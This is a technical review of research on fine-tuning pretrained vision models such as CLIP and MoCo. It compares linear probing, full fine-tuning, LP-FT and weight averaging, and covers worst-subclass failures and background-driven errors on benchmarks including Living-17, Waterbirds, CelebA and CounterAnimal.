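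The multimodal models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the leading models of December 2026 recognise rare species. The gap in accuracy between the newer models and their image encoders may also be quite different.

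## How fine-tuning changes the benefit of pretraining

Developers usually adapt a pretrained model to their own labels, which can undo part of the benefit of pretraining. On Living-17, a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 was about six points less accurate on unseen animals than a linear probe, though slightly more accurate on familiar ones. Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call feature distortion.

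### Feature distortion

Their analysis uses a network with two linear layers, whose output is vᵀBx. The matrix B turns an input x into features, and the final layer v, called the head, turns the features into an answer. A linear probe trains only v, while full fine-tuning trains both, usually starting with a random or zero v. Both methods minimise the squared error on the source data,

L(v, B) = ‖XBᵀv − Y‖²,

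where each row of X is a source input and Y holds the correct outputs. The gradient for the features is

∇_B L = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX.

Because of the X at the end, training leaves Bu unchanged for any direction u perpendicular to all the source inputs, as in the earlier theorem on initial weights. Here, though, the same head is applied to both the features that changed and those that did not. Training fits the head to the changed features, which makes its predictions from the unchanged ones inaccurate.

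An invented example with two input numbers and one feature shows the effect. The correct output is 20x₁ + 20x₂, and every source input has x₂ = 0. The pretrained feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂, is ideal because multiplying it by 20/3 always gives the correct output.

| Method | Feature after training | Head | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3x₁ + 3x₂ | 6.67 | 20x₁ + 20x₂ |
| Full fine-tuning, starting with a head of 0 | 5x₁ + 3x₂ | 4 | 20x₁ + 12x₂ |

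Let b be the feature's weight on x₁. With very small training steps, full fine-tuning changes b² and v² by equal amounts, so b² − v² stays at its initial value of 9. Fitting the source data also requires bv = 20, which gives b = 5 and v = 4. Both methods fit the source perfectly, but for an input that varies only in x₂, the fine-tuned network's output is 40% too small.

The example also suggests training a linear probe first to avoid this distortion, then fine-tuning the whole network from the probe's head. In the example, the probe has no error on the source data, so the gradient is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this two-step method, known as LP-FT, avoids distortion when the pretrained features are perfect. They have no such guarantee for imperfect features, but a better initial head should leave less for fine-tuning to change.

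They also prove a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning outside the source directions. It grows with

φ² = |(v₀ᵀv⋆)² − (v⋆ᵀv⋆)²|,

which measures how far the initial head v₀ is from the ideal head v⋆. The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early can't remove the error. It says little when the pretrained features are poor, because the features' own error is subtracted from it.

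Measurements on real networks agree with the direction of the theory's prediction, but the effect is small. On Living-17, full fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Some movement in the target features is expected because unseen subclasses share many features with familiar ones, as bears do, for example. The two-step method moved both sets of features about a twentieth as far.

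### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on six source datasets and ten target sets, choosing training settings by source accuracy. Average source accuracy was 85.1% with full fine-tuning, 82.9% with linear probing and 85.7% with the two-step method. The table gives target accuracies in percent, ordered by linear probing's advantage over full fine-tuning. The two-step figures for the four ImageNet shifts are from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023).

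| Source | Target | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, which imitates the original test set | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| Entity-30 | Unseen subclasses | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a separate dataset with most of the same categories | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Living-17 | Unseen subclasses | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
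| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

The probe's average advantage of 7 points comes mostly from the last row, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Its advantage was 2.5 and 4.4 points on the two tests with unseen subclasses, so the average overstates how much accuracy full fine-tuning loses on a new breed, at least with the MoCo-v2 network used for those two tests.

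The cost was larger with CLIP. The next table shows Living-17 results for three pretrained networks.

| Pretrained network | Method | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Probit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | Full fine-tuning | 97.1 | 77.8 | 1.13 |
| MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | Two-step | 97.8 | 82.6 | 1.08 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Full fine-tuning | 94.7 | 67.3 | 1.17 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Two-step | 95.6 | 77.0 | 0.97 |
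| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Full fine-tuning | 97.8 | 81.5 | 1.12 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Two-step | 98.0 | 86.1 | 0.97 |

The probit distance was 1.23 for the ResNet-50 trained from scratch and between 0.80 and 0.89 for the linear probes. By this measure, full fine-tuning erased 70% to 85% of the probes' improvement. The fine-tuned networks were still 9 to 23 points more accurate on unseen animals than the network trained from scratch. The two-step method had the highest source accuracy in all three cases, but its target accuracy was slightly below the probe's for both CLIP networks.

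Early stopping recovered only part of the loss. When Kumar and colleagues used labelled target images to choose each method's settings and stopping point, the accuracy of fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on unseen animals rose to 84.4%. The two-step method reached 87.9% and the probe 88.3%.

### When full fine-tuning does better

A linear probe can't improve poor features. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with MoCo-v1, an older network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse, full fine-tuning this time did better than the probe on both seen subclasses (96% vs. 92%) and unseen ones (71% vs. 66%).

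Full fine-tuning also does better than the probe when the target closely resembles the source. It beat the probe by almost 10 points on CIFAR-10.1 and by a small margin on ImageNetV2. Distortion matters little if the target has few directions that the source lacks, and fine-tuning's better fit to the source carries over to the target.

Feature quality may also explain a later result that seems to contradict the original comparison. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven ways of adapting a model across six image domains, including photographs, infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest average accuracy on other domains, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues had warned that features learned from ImageNet alone are not very good for drawings and similar images, and did not expect probing to win there. A developer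 therefore can't assume that freezing the network is safer without checking how well the frozen features suit the task.

### Robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues observed that models lost all their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 during fine-tuning but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Effective robustness peaked higher partway through fine-tuning with larger networks and larger pretraining sets, but it still declined afterward.

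Andreassen and colleagues tested whether the models were simply forgetting their pretraining. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, its ImageNet accuracy fell only to 63%, but its effective robustness on the new CIFAR-10 test set did not improve. Fine-tuning on the hardest CIFAR-10 images raised the peak in effective robustness but lowered final accuracy.

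Source accuracy is also a poor indicator of the loss. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet twice, with learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data.

### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simple remedy called WiSE-FT. It fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages each weight with its value in the zero-shot model:

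θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

Here θ₀ is the zero-shot weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra compute. The table shows accuracies in percent for the largest CLIP model with α = 0.5.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning on ImageNet | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
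| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |

The averaged model beat both of the models it came from on every test set. The method also helped on six other shifts, including camera traps and satellite images. Across these six, it raised performance on shifted data by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered performance on source data by at most 0.3 points.

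The reason is clearest when fine-tuning changes only the head. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs, so when the two disagree, the combined prediction tends to match that of the more confident model. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident on most of the shifted test sets.

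Averaging every layer has no such simple explanation. If you average the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points, the result usually does no better than chance. The zero-shot and fine-tuned models share a starting point, however, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between their weights. This was observed in the networks tested and may not hold if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* reports a fine-tuning method for which α = 0.5 was not close to the best choice, and suggests that the method may have moved the weights out of the region where averaging works.

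Wortsman and colleagues did not test their method on withheld subclasses. Kumar and colleagues thought it was promising for their own datasets, which include Living-17 and Entity-30. But it requires a pretrained model that can already classify images without further training, so it would not apply directly to MoCo-v2.

### Near-total losses after fine-tuning

More pretraining data can apparently make a model less robust after fine-tuning. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each of four CLIP ViT-B/32 models on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs labelled with 196 kinds of car. They used CLIP's text-based classifier instead of a new head. They trained for ten passes through the data in batches of 64, using stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 and momentum of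 0.9, and then tested the models on ImageNet.

| Pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy before (%) | ImageNet accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 100 million pairs | 52.5 | 43.9 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | About 60 | 14.2 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | About 60 | 5.7 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 66.6 | 6.8 |

This test measures forgetting, not the subclass gap, because ImageNet covers dogs, furniture and much else that a car classifier never has to label.

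Hwang and colleagues' main benchmark is somewhat closer to the problem. They fine-tuned models on each of eight altered or shifted versions of ImageNet in turn and tested them on the other seven. The average accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/16 pretrained on 2 billion LAION pairs fell from 53.5% to 16.1% after fine-tuning. The same model pretrained on 400 million pairs started lower, at 50.2%, but ended higher, at 19.0%. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 lost 21 and 26 points, while models trained on ImageNet labels alone had no comparable drop.

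Most of the collapse depended on the training settings. The researchers repeated the benchmark with AdamW, an optimiser that makes smaller changes to weights whose gradients are consistently large, and a learning rate of 0.00001. The model pretrained on 2 billion pairs lost 2.6 points instead of 37.4. Subtracting the losses from the starting accuracies gives this model an average accuracy of about 51% after fine-tuning, compared with 47% to 49% for the two models pretrained on 400 million pairs. It still lost slightly more than they did, but it was again the most accurate.

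Using AdamW did not by itself prevent the damage, and at a learning rate of 0.001 it did even more damage than SGD. Lowering the learning rate with SGD mostly delayed the damage. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on only a few ImageNet images per class, accuracy collapsed on ImageNet itself as well as on the shifted sets.

*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (Kumar, Shen and colleagues, 2022) had already identified a reason SGD might harm these models. In vision transformers pretrained with AdamW, the first layer, which converts patches of the image into vectors, had much larger gradients than the rest. SGD applies one learning rate to every layer, so it changes the first layer too much or the others too little. The table shows the effects for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over five shifts that include Living-17.

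| Fine-tuning method | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| AdamW | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| SGD with the first layer frozen | 92.1 | 75.9 |

Freezing less than 1% of the weights recovered almost all of the difference. An obvious next experiment is to freeze the same layer in Hwang and colleagues' benchmark. They froze a different layer, deep in the network, where fine-tuning had changed the model's internal representation most, and this made the loss worse.

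Feature distortion from a random head can't explain the collapse, because the CLIP models started with a working text-based classifier. In a related experiment on models already fine-tuned on ImageNet, the two-step method barely helped. It lost 37.1 points, compared with 38.1 for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.0 for a linear probe. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally cut the loss to 21.6 points, and giving the pretrained weights 90% of the average cut it to 2.4. The researchers chose the 90% figure using the test results, so a developer might not find one that works as well in advance.

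### Work from 2025 and 2026

The two-step method has worked in some new settings but not in others. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) studied models that several organisations train together without sharing their data and then adapt individually. The two-step method consistently did better than full fine-tuning and distorted the shared features less. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that with little labelled data, tuning the whole network often lowers performance, even after an initial probe.

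For CLIP, many newer methods try to keep the model close to its pretrained state. One of them, FLYP, turns each class label into a caption and continues CLIP's original training on the resulting pairs, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) explains. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) aims to preserve the relative positions of CLIP's image and text vectors. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) includes a comparison of older methods, all fine-tuned on ImageNet:

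| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on ImageNetV2, sketches and renditions (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.4 | 62.6 | 50.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 60.4 | 36.6 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 64.7 | 48.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5 | 66.6 | 47.6 |

Weight averaging, the older of the two remedies, still has the best average accuracy across the three shifts. Neither remedy fully recovers the zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-A.

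Ordinary fine-tuning, the baseline in this table, scored 65.6% on ImageNet-R here but 52.4% in Kumar and colleagues' experiment with what appears to be the same CLIP network, so part of the apparent benefit of a new method may come from a poorly tuned baseline. Training length also matters. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that as fine-tuning continued, the model fitted the source data better but became less accurate on shifted data.

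These comparisons mostly use shifted versions of ImageNet and camera-trap photographs, so the 2022 experiments still appear to be the main evidence on fine-tuning and unseen subclasses.

Recent theory addresses a case that the original analysis left out, in which the task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, assume that the correct output is

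y = Σ max(0, wᵢᵀx),

summed over m + 1 features, of which pretraining has learned m. A linear probe can't supply the missing feature, so its head partly compensates by giving the known features the wrong weights. Fine-tuning from that head at a single learning rate then still distorts the known features, and the two-step method does not reach zero error.

Boursier and Flammarion show that training the head much faster than the features avoids most of this distortion. In the limit, the existing features stay fixed while the network learns the missing one. The number of examples needed grows linearly with the input dimension and does not depend on how many features the network already has.

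The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, mutually perpendicular features and a head that trains infinitely faster than the rest of the network. It also covers only error on the same kind of data as the training set, so it doesn't directly apply to unseen subclasses. Kumar and colleagues had tried a practical version on Living-17 with MoCo-v2, training the head ten times faster than the rest. Target accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.4%, about 60% of the way to the linear probe's accuracy.

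## Subclasses that fail while average accuracy is high

Living-17 has 68 subclasses, so a model that mislabels almost every image of one subclass loses little more than a point of average accuracy. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, looked for such failures in 11 pretrained models across nine datasets. One of the worst was on Living-17, where a zero-shot CLIP ResNet-50 averaged 86.7% accuracy but scored only 6.0% on its worst subclass.

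### Living-17 with every subclass in training

For this test, Zhang and Ré changed the original BREEDS task. They wanted to study groups that are present in the training data, so they added images of the target subclasses to the training set and tested on all 68 subclasses. According to their appendix, they added 5% of the images of each target subclass, or roughly 65 photographs. But the group sizes they list range from 1,009 to 1,076 photographs, which would be expected if they had pooled all the subclasses and used 80% of the images for training. In either case, the labelled data includes every subclass, so the results measure worst-group accuracy, not the subclass gap.

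They compared zero-shot classification with two methods that keep CLIP frozen and learn from labelled images. One is a linear probe. The other is an adapter, a small network that turns CLIP's image vector u into

f(u) = W₂ᵀ max(0, W₁ᵀu),

where W₁ and W₂ are trained weights. The prediction is the label whose text vector lies closest to f(u).

| Method | ResNet-50, worst subclass (%) | ResNet-50, average (%) | ViT-L/14, worst subclass (%) | ViT-L/14, average (%) |
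|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 6.0 | 86.7 | 4.0 | 86.6 |
| Zero-shot, with the group named in the description | 30.0 | 90.6 | 48.0 | 96.6 |
| Linear probe | 53.3 | 90.8 | 84.0 | 98.6 |
| Adapter | 70.7 | 94.0 | 82.8 | 98.2 |

The preprint's introduction attributes the 6.0% to CelebA, but the tables in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version give it for Living-17.

ImageNet has 50 test photographs of each subclass, so 6.0% accuracy means three correct answers. Picking the worst of 68 small groups exaggerates any failure, but chance doesn't explain most of the gap between 86.7% and 6.0%. If a model were 86.7% accurate on every subclass, chance would lower its worst measured accuracy only to about 75%. A badly chosen template is also an unlikely cause, because Zhang and Ré tried several and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.

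The larger network did no better without labels, but labels helped it much more. A linear probe, which can only draw straight boundaries between CLIP's existing features, raised its worst-subclass accuracy from 4.0% to 84.0%. The features must therefore have separated the failing subclass from the other labels quite well.

### Why one description can miss a subclass

Living-17 has separate labels for apes and monkeys. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) found that standard zero-shot classification labelled only 14% of gibbons correctly, compared with 93.5% of other apes. Gibbons are apes, but they are smaller than most and look more like monkeys. They may also be the worst subclass in Zhang and Ré's test, though that paper doesn't name that subclass.

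A zero-shot classifier represents the whole class "ape" with one text vector. If the embeddings of gibbon photographs lie closer to the vector for "monkey", the classifier labels them as monkeys, even if they form a distinct cluster.

An invented two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the text vector for "ape" points at 0° and the one for "monkey" at 60°, while image vectors point at 10° for gorillas, 40° for gibbons and 70° for monkeys. The zero-shot boundary is halfway between the two text vectors, at 30°, so gibbons are classified as monkeys. Then suppose the user adds the descriptions "gorilla" at 5°, "chimpanzee" at 10° and "gibbon" at 45°.

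| Method | Boundary | Prediction for gibbons |
|---|---|---|
| One description for each label | 30° | Monkey |
| Average of the four ape descriptions | 37° | Monkey |
| Closest single description | 52.5° | Ape |
| Linear classifier trained on labelled photographs | About 55° | Ape |

Averaging fails for gibbons because most of the ape descriptions fit typical apes and move the average away from gibbons. Using only the closest description works as long as the user thinks to include one for gibbons.

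Zhang and Ré found that, across CLIP networks, worst-group accuracy was higher when images from different groups under one label had more similar vectors. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that classes whose images had more widely spread vectors tended to have lower accuracy.

### Adding subclass names and other descriptions

*CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) replaces each broad label with a list of subclass names. CLIP computes a probability for every subclass name and, separately, for every broad label. The method multiplies each subclass's probability by that of its broad label, then returns the broad label of the subclass with the highest product. The researchers tested a large CLIP network with the dataset's exact list of subclasses, and again with lists written by the language model GPT-3.

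| Task | Broad labels only (%) | Exact subclass names (%) | GPT-3's subclass names (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 91.1 | 93.8 | 91.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 79.8 | 90.7 | 81.7 |
| Entity-13 | 77.5 | 92.6 | 78.1 |
| Entity-30 | 70.3 | 88.9 | 71.7 |

Giving CLIP the exact subclass names raised accuracy by up to 18.5 points, so CLIP often recognised the subclass but failed to connect it with the broad label. But developers can't name subclasses they don't yet know about, and using GPT-3's guesses instead recovered only a small part of the gain. Some subclasses are also hard to guess from the broad label. For example, Entity-30's "fruit" includes acorns.

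Exact subclass names help most when the labels are broad. When Novack and colleagues tested CLIP at successive levels of ImageNet's hierarchy, these names raised accuracy from 67.4% to 97.1% at the broadest level but only from 63.0% to 65.1% at the finest level they report.

Moayeri and colleagues extended the idea beyond subclasses, because objects vary in other ways too. CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones. Their method asks a language model for each label's possible kinds, states and surroundings, among other things, which gives hundreds of descriptions. The score for label c is

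s_c(x) = (1/k) Σ cos(x, t),

where x is the image vector and the sum runs over the k text vectors t for that label that lie closest to the image. They used k = 16. The next table gives averages over the four BREEDS tasks for CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on each label's worst subclass, averaged (%) | Accuracy on the worst fifth of subclasses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One description for each label | 78.2 | 48.4 | 35.9 |
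| CHiLS with generated subclass names | 79.4 | 52.7 | 38.4 |
| Closest 16 descriptions | 79.5 | 51.2 | 38.6 |

Both methods helped the worst subclasses more than the average, but only by 2 to 4 points. Labelled images gave far larger gains in Zhang and Ré's tests, where the training data included every subclass.

Averaging over all the descriptions favours typical images. As k falls, average accuracy and accuracy on the worst labels both rise at first. Below a certain point, accuracy on the worst labels keeps rising but average accuracy falls, because a single misleading description can then decide the answer.

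The language model can also introduce errors. Moayeri and colleagues found no inaccuracies in the 300 answers they checked, but in Living-17 the model listed gibbons, which illustrate the problem it is meant to fix, under both ape and monkey.

Ambiguous wording causes a different kind of failure. *From What to How* (2025) reports over 220 cases in which CLIP responds to the wrong concept, including "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. In its tests, CLIP was less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers were, but much worse at handling ambiguous labels. Fuller descriptions helped by varying amounts.

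### Waterbirds

A subclass can also fail because the background misleads the model. For Waterbirds, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives an OpenAI CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on each combination of bird and background:

| Bird | On water (%) | On land (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Landbird | 90.5 | 99.1 |

The model recognises each kind of bird more easily in its usual setting. It was not trained on Waterbirds, so it must have learned the association between bird and setting during pretraining.

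Zhang and Ré found much lower worst-group accuracies, from 25.7% to 47.0% across five CLIP networks. Differences in label wording may explain part of the disagreement. Naming the background in the label, as in "a waterbird on a land background", raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 55.9% with ResNet-50, but by only 1.7 points with ViT-L/14.

Training on labelled Waterbirds images can lower worst-group accuracy, since pretraining doesn't stop a model from learning the task's biases. A linear probe on the ResNet-50 raised average accuracy from 92.2% to 93.5% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 7.9%. On ViT-L/14, the probe raised worst-group accuracy from 25.7% to 65.9%, so the outcome depends on the network as well as the data.

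Yang and colleagues tested how the choice of pretraining affects ordinary training on Waterbirds, and also retrained the last layer with Deep Feature Reweighting. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the case where the researchers knew the groups.

| Network | Pretraining data | Ordinary training (%) | Last layer retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet with labels, 1.2 million images | 76.5 | 90.2 |
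| ViT-B | ImageNet with labels, 1.2 million images | 51.2 | 80.4 |
| ViT-B | Larger ImageNet collection with labels, 14 million images | 69.9 | 87.2 |
| ViT-B | Instagram photographs with hashtags, 3.6 billion images | 82.7 | 87.5 |
| ViT-B (CLIP) | LAION, 2.3 billion image-text pairs | 39.6 | 75.5 |
| ViT-B (CLIP) | OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs | 40.4 | 78.2 |

The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 beat the LAION-trained CLIP network by 37 points, but most of that difference may come from the architecture. With the same type of network, ImageNet pretraining beat CLIP pretraining by only 12 points.

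Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied pretraining datasets improve worst-group accuracy. The three ViT-B networks trained on labels or hashtags fit this conclusion, with worst-group accuracy rising from 51.2% to 82.7%. CLIP is an exception, since it did worse despite having far more training data than ImageNet offers. Unsuitable fine-tuning settings might be part of the reason, because they can badly damage CLIP networks.

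The individual figures are also noisy. In the study's main results, an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ordinary training averaged 69.1% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The LAION network scored higher when the researchers chose its settings without group labels (45.2%) than with them (39.6%).

Retraining the last layer improved all six networks and almost doubled the CLIP networks' worst-group accuracy. Most of the information needed to recognise a waterbird on land was still in their features. But the method needs labelled examples of the neglected group. On Living-17, where the test subclasses are absent from the training data, it did slightly worse than ordinary training, and none of the other methods tested raised worst-group accuracy by more than about 5 points.

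### CelebA and adapters for rare groups

Blond men are the rarest group in CelebA's blond-hair task, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Zero-shot CLIP is used without training on this imbalanced set. In Zhang and Ré's tests, training on the labels raised average accuracy but sharply lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group.

| Method | ResNet-50, worst group (%) | ResNet-50, average (%) | ViT-L/14, worst group (%) | ViT-L/14, average (%) |
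|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.0 | 81.9 | 62.1 | 71.9 |
| Linear probe | 11.9 | 94.7 | 28.3 | 94.7 |
| Adapter | 36.1 | 94.2 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Average of zero-shot and probe weights | 85.6 | 88.6 | 80.0 | 87.4 |
| Contrastive adapter | 90.0 | 90.7 | 84.6 | 90.4 |

A developer who looked only at average accuracy would choose the linear probe, which is the worst option for blond men. Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024) found the same pattern in *Cross-Modality Debiasing*, where their own CLIP adapter averaged 95.3% accuracy but reached 44.2% on its worst group.

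Zhang and Ré's remedy, the contrastive adapter, has the same structure as an ordinary adapter but a different training objective. For each label, training takes the images that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies and moves their vectors closer to those of correctly classified images with the same label, and away from those of very similar images with other labels. It also repeats the misclassified images until there are as many of them as correctly classified ones. Training uses CLIP's mistakes in place of the missing group labels, but the researchers still used group labels on validation images to choose their settings.

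On Waterbirds, the contrastive adapter raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 83.7%. On Living-17, it reached 62.0%, compared with 70.7% for the ordinary adapter. When the subclasses are about equally common, ordinary training already works fairly well, so focusing more on CLIP's mistakes doesn't improve accuracy further.

Pang and colleagues use text descriptions of the groups, such as male and female, instead of labels for individual images. They train an adapter until its image vectors no longer indicate which description fits. A second term in the objective keeps the new vectors close to the originals so that they remain useful for other distinctions. They report that this consistently improved worst-group accuracy over zero-shot CLIP. The developer still has to know which groups to describe.

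### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

A model can improve its worst-group accuracy by assigning a rare label too often. Yang and colleagues show this by measuring precision, the share of images given a label that belong to it. On CelebA, a method that minimises the worst group's loss raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0%, but the lower of the two labels' precisions, presumably that of "blond", fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. The model missed fewer blond men but probably labelled many more dark-haired people as blond. A similar drop in precision in medical diagnosis could mean many more false alarms.

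Worst-group accuracy also requires group labels, which developers often lack. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the label the model handles worst is a useful substitute for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Averaged over 12 datasets, models chosen this way had a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below the best available, compared with 10.2 points below for models chosen by overall accuracy. This measure can miss a failure on gibbons if the model does well on the other apes, because accuracy on the whole "ape" label may still be high.

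### CounterAnimal and correlations learned from the web

Most tests of spurious correlations target the ones that ImageNet models learn. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test, CounterAnimal, around those that CLIP learns. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they used a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION to find an "easy" background, where the model's accuracy was highest, and a "hard" one, where it was lowest. They kept only animals for which the difference exceeded 5 percentage points. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow, for example, but only 70.9% of those on grass.

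Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard backgrounds. The probit distance in the table compares easy with hard accuracy.

| Network | Pretraining data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Probit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, used to select the images | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 | 0.78 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 | 0.61 |
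| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 | 0.54 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 | 0.42 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp, a filtered web collection | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 | 0.40 |

Moving from ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-bigG/14 with the same LAION data cut the drop by almost half but the probit distance by less than a quarter. Higher overall accuracy therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement. Increasing LAION from 400 million to 2 billion pairs helped little, reducing the drop by about one point for ViT-B/16 and by less than two for ViT-L/14. The filtered DataComp collection did better than LAION with the same network.

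ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models when the background changed from easy to hard. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP doesn't always generalise better. But they selected the photographs by a CLIP model's errors, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage, just as ImageNet-A disadvantages the ResNet-50 whose errors were used to select it. The model used for the selection has the largest drop in the table, 6.7 points more than the same network trained on OpenAI's data. To limit this problem, the researchers left out that network type and the 400-million-pair LAION data when they compared sizes. The persistent drops in other CLIP models are good evidence of a shared weakness, but the test is a poor basis for ranking CLIP against ImageNet models.

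A second objection is that the drop may have causes other than the background, because photographs with different backgrounds may also differ in pose, distance or lighting. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid parts of each image from CLIP and measured how much each part had contributed to the prediction. They counted an error as background-driven if the important parts lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP ViT-B/16 mislabelled 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. By this count, the background explains between one and two points of the 14.5-point rise in the error rate. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

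This count may be too low, because the method could still attribute an error to the animal when the animal's shape narrows the choice to two similar cats and the background decides between them. However, *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports the objection with a different approach, testing CLIP models with a method that isolates the object from its background. The drops were still around 10 points for a strong model trained on DataComp and around 6 for one trained on DFN-5B, another filtered collection. Reliance on the background therefore can't be the whole explanation.

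### Newer models on edited backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a test called COVAR to separate the effect of the background from other differences. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They also made edits that changed the object's size, viewpoint or orientation. People who compared the edited pictures with the originals gave them an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, according to the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*.

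Changing only the setting lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 24 points on average. Accuracy hardly changed for three of the 33 classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others, so the average again didn't show how severe some failures were. The researchers then tested 18 CLIP-style models, including SigLIP 2.

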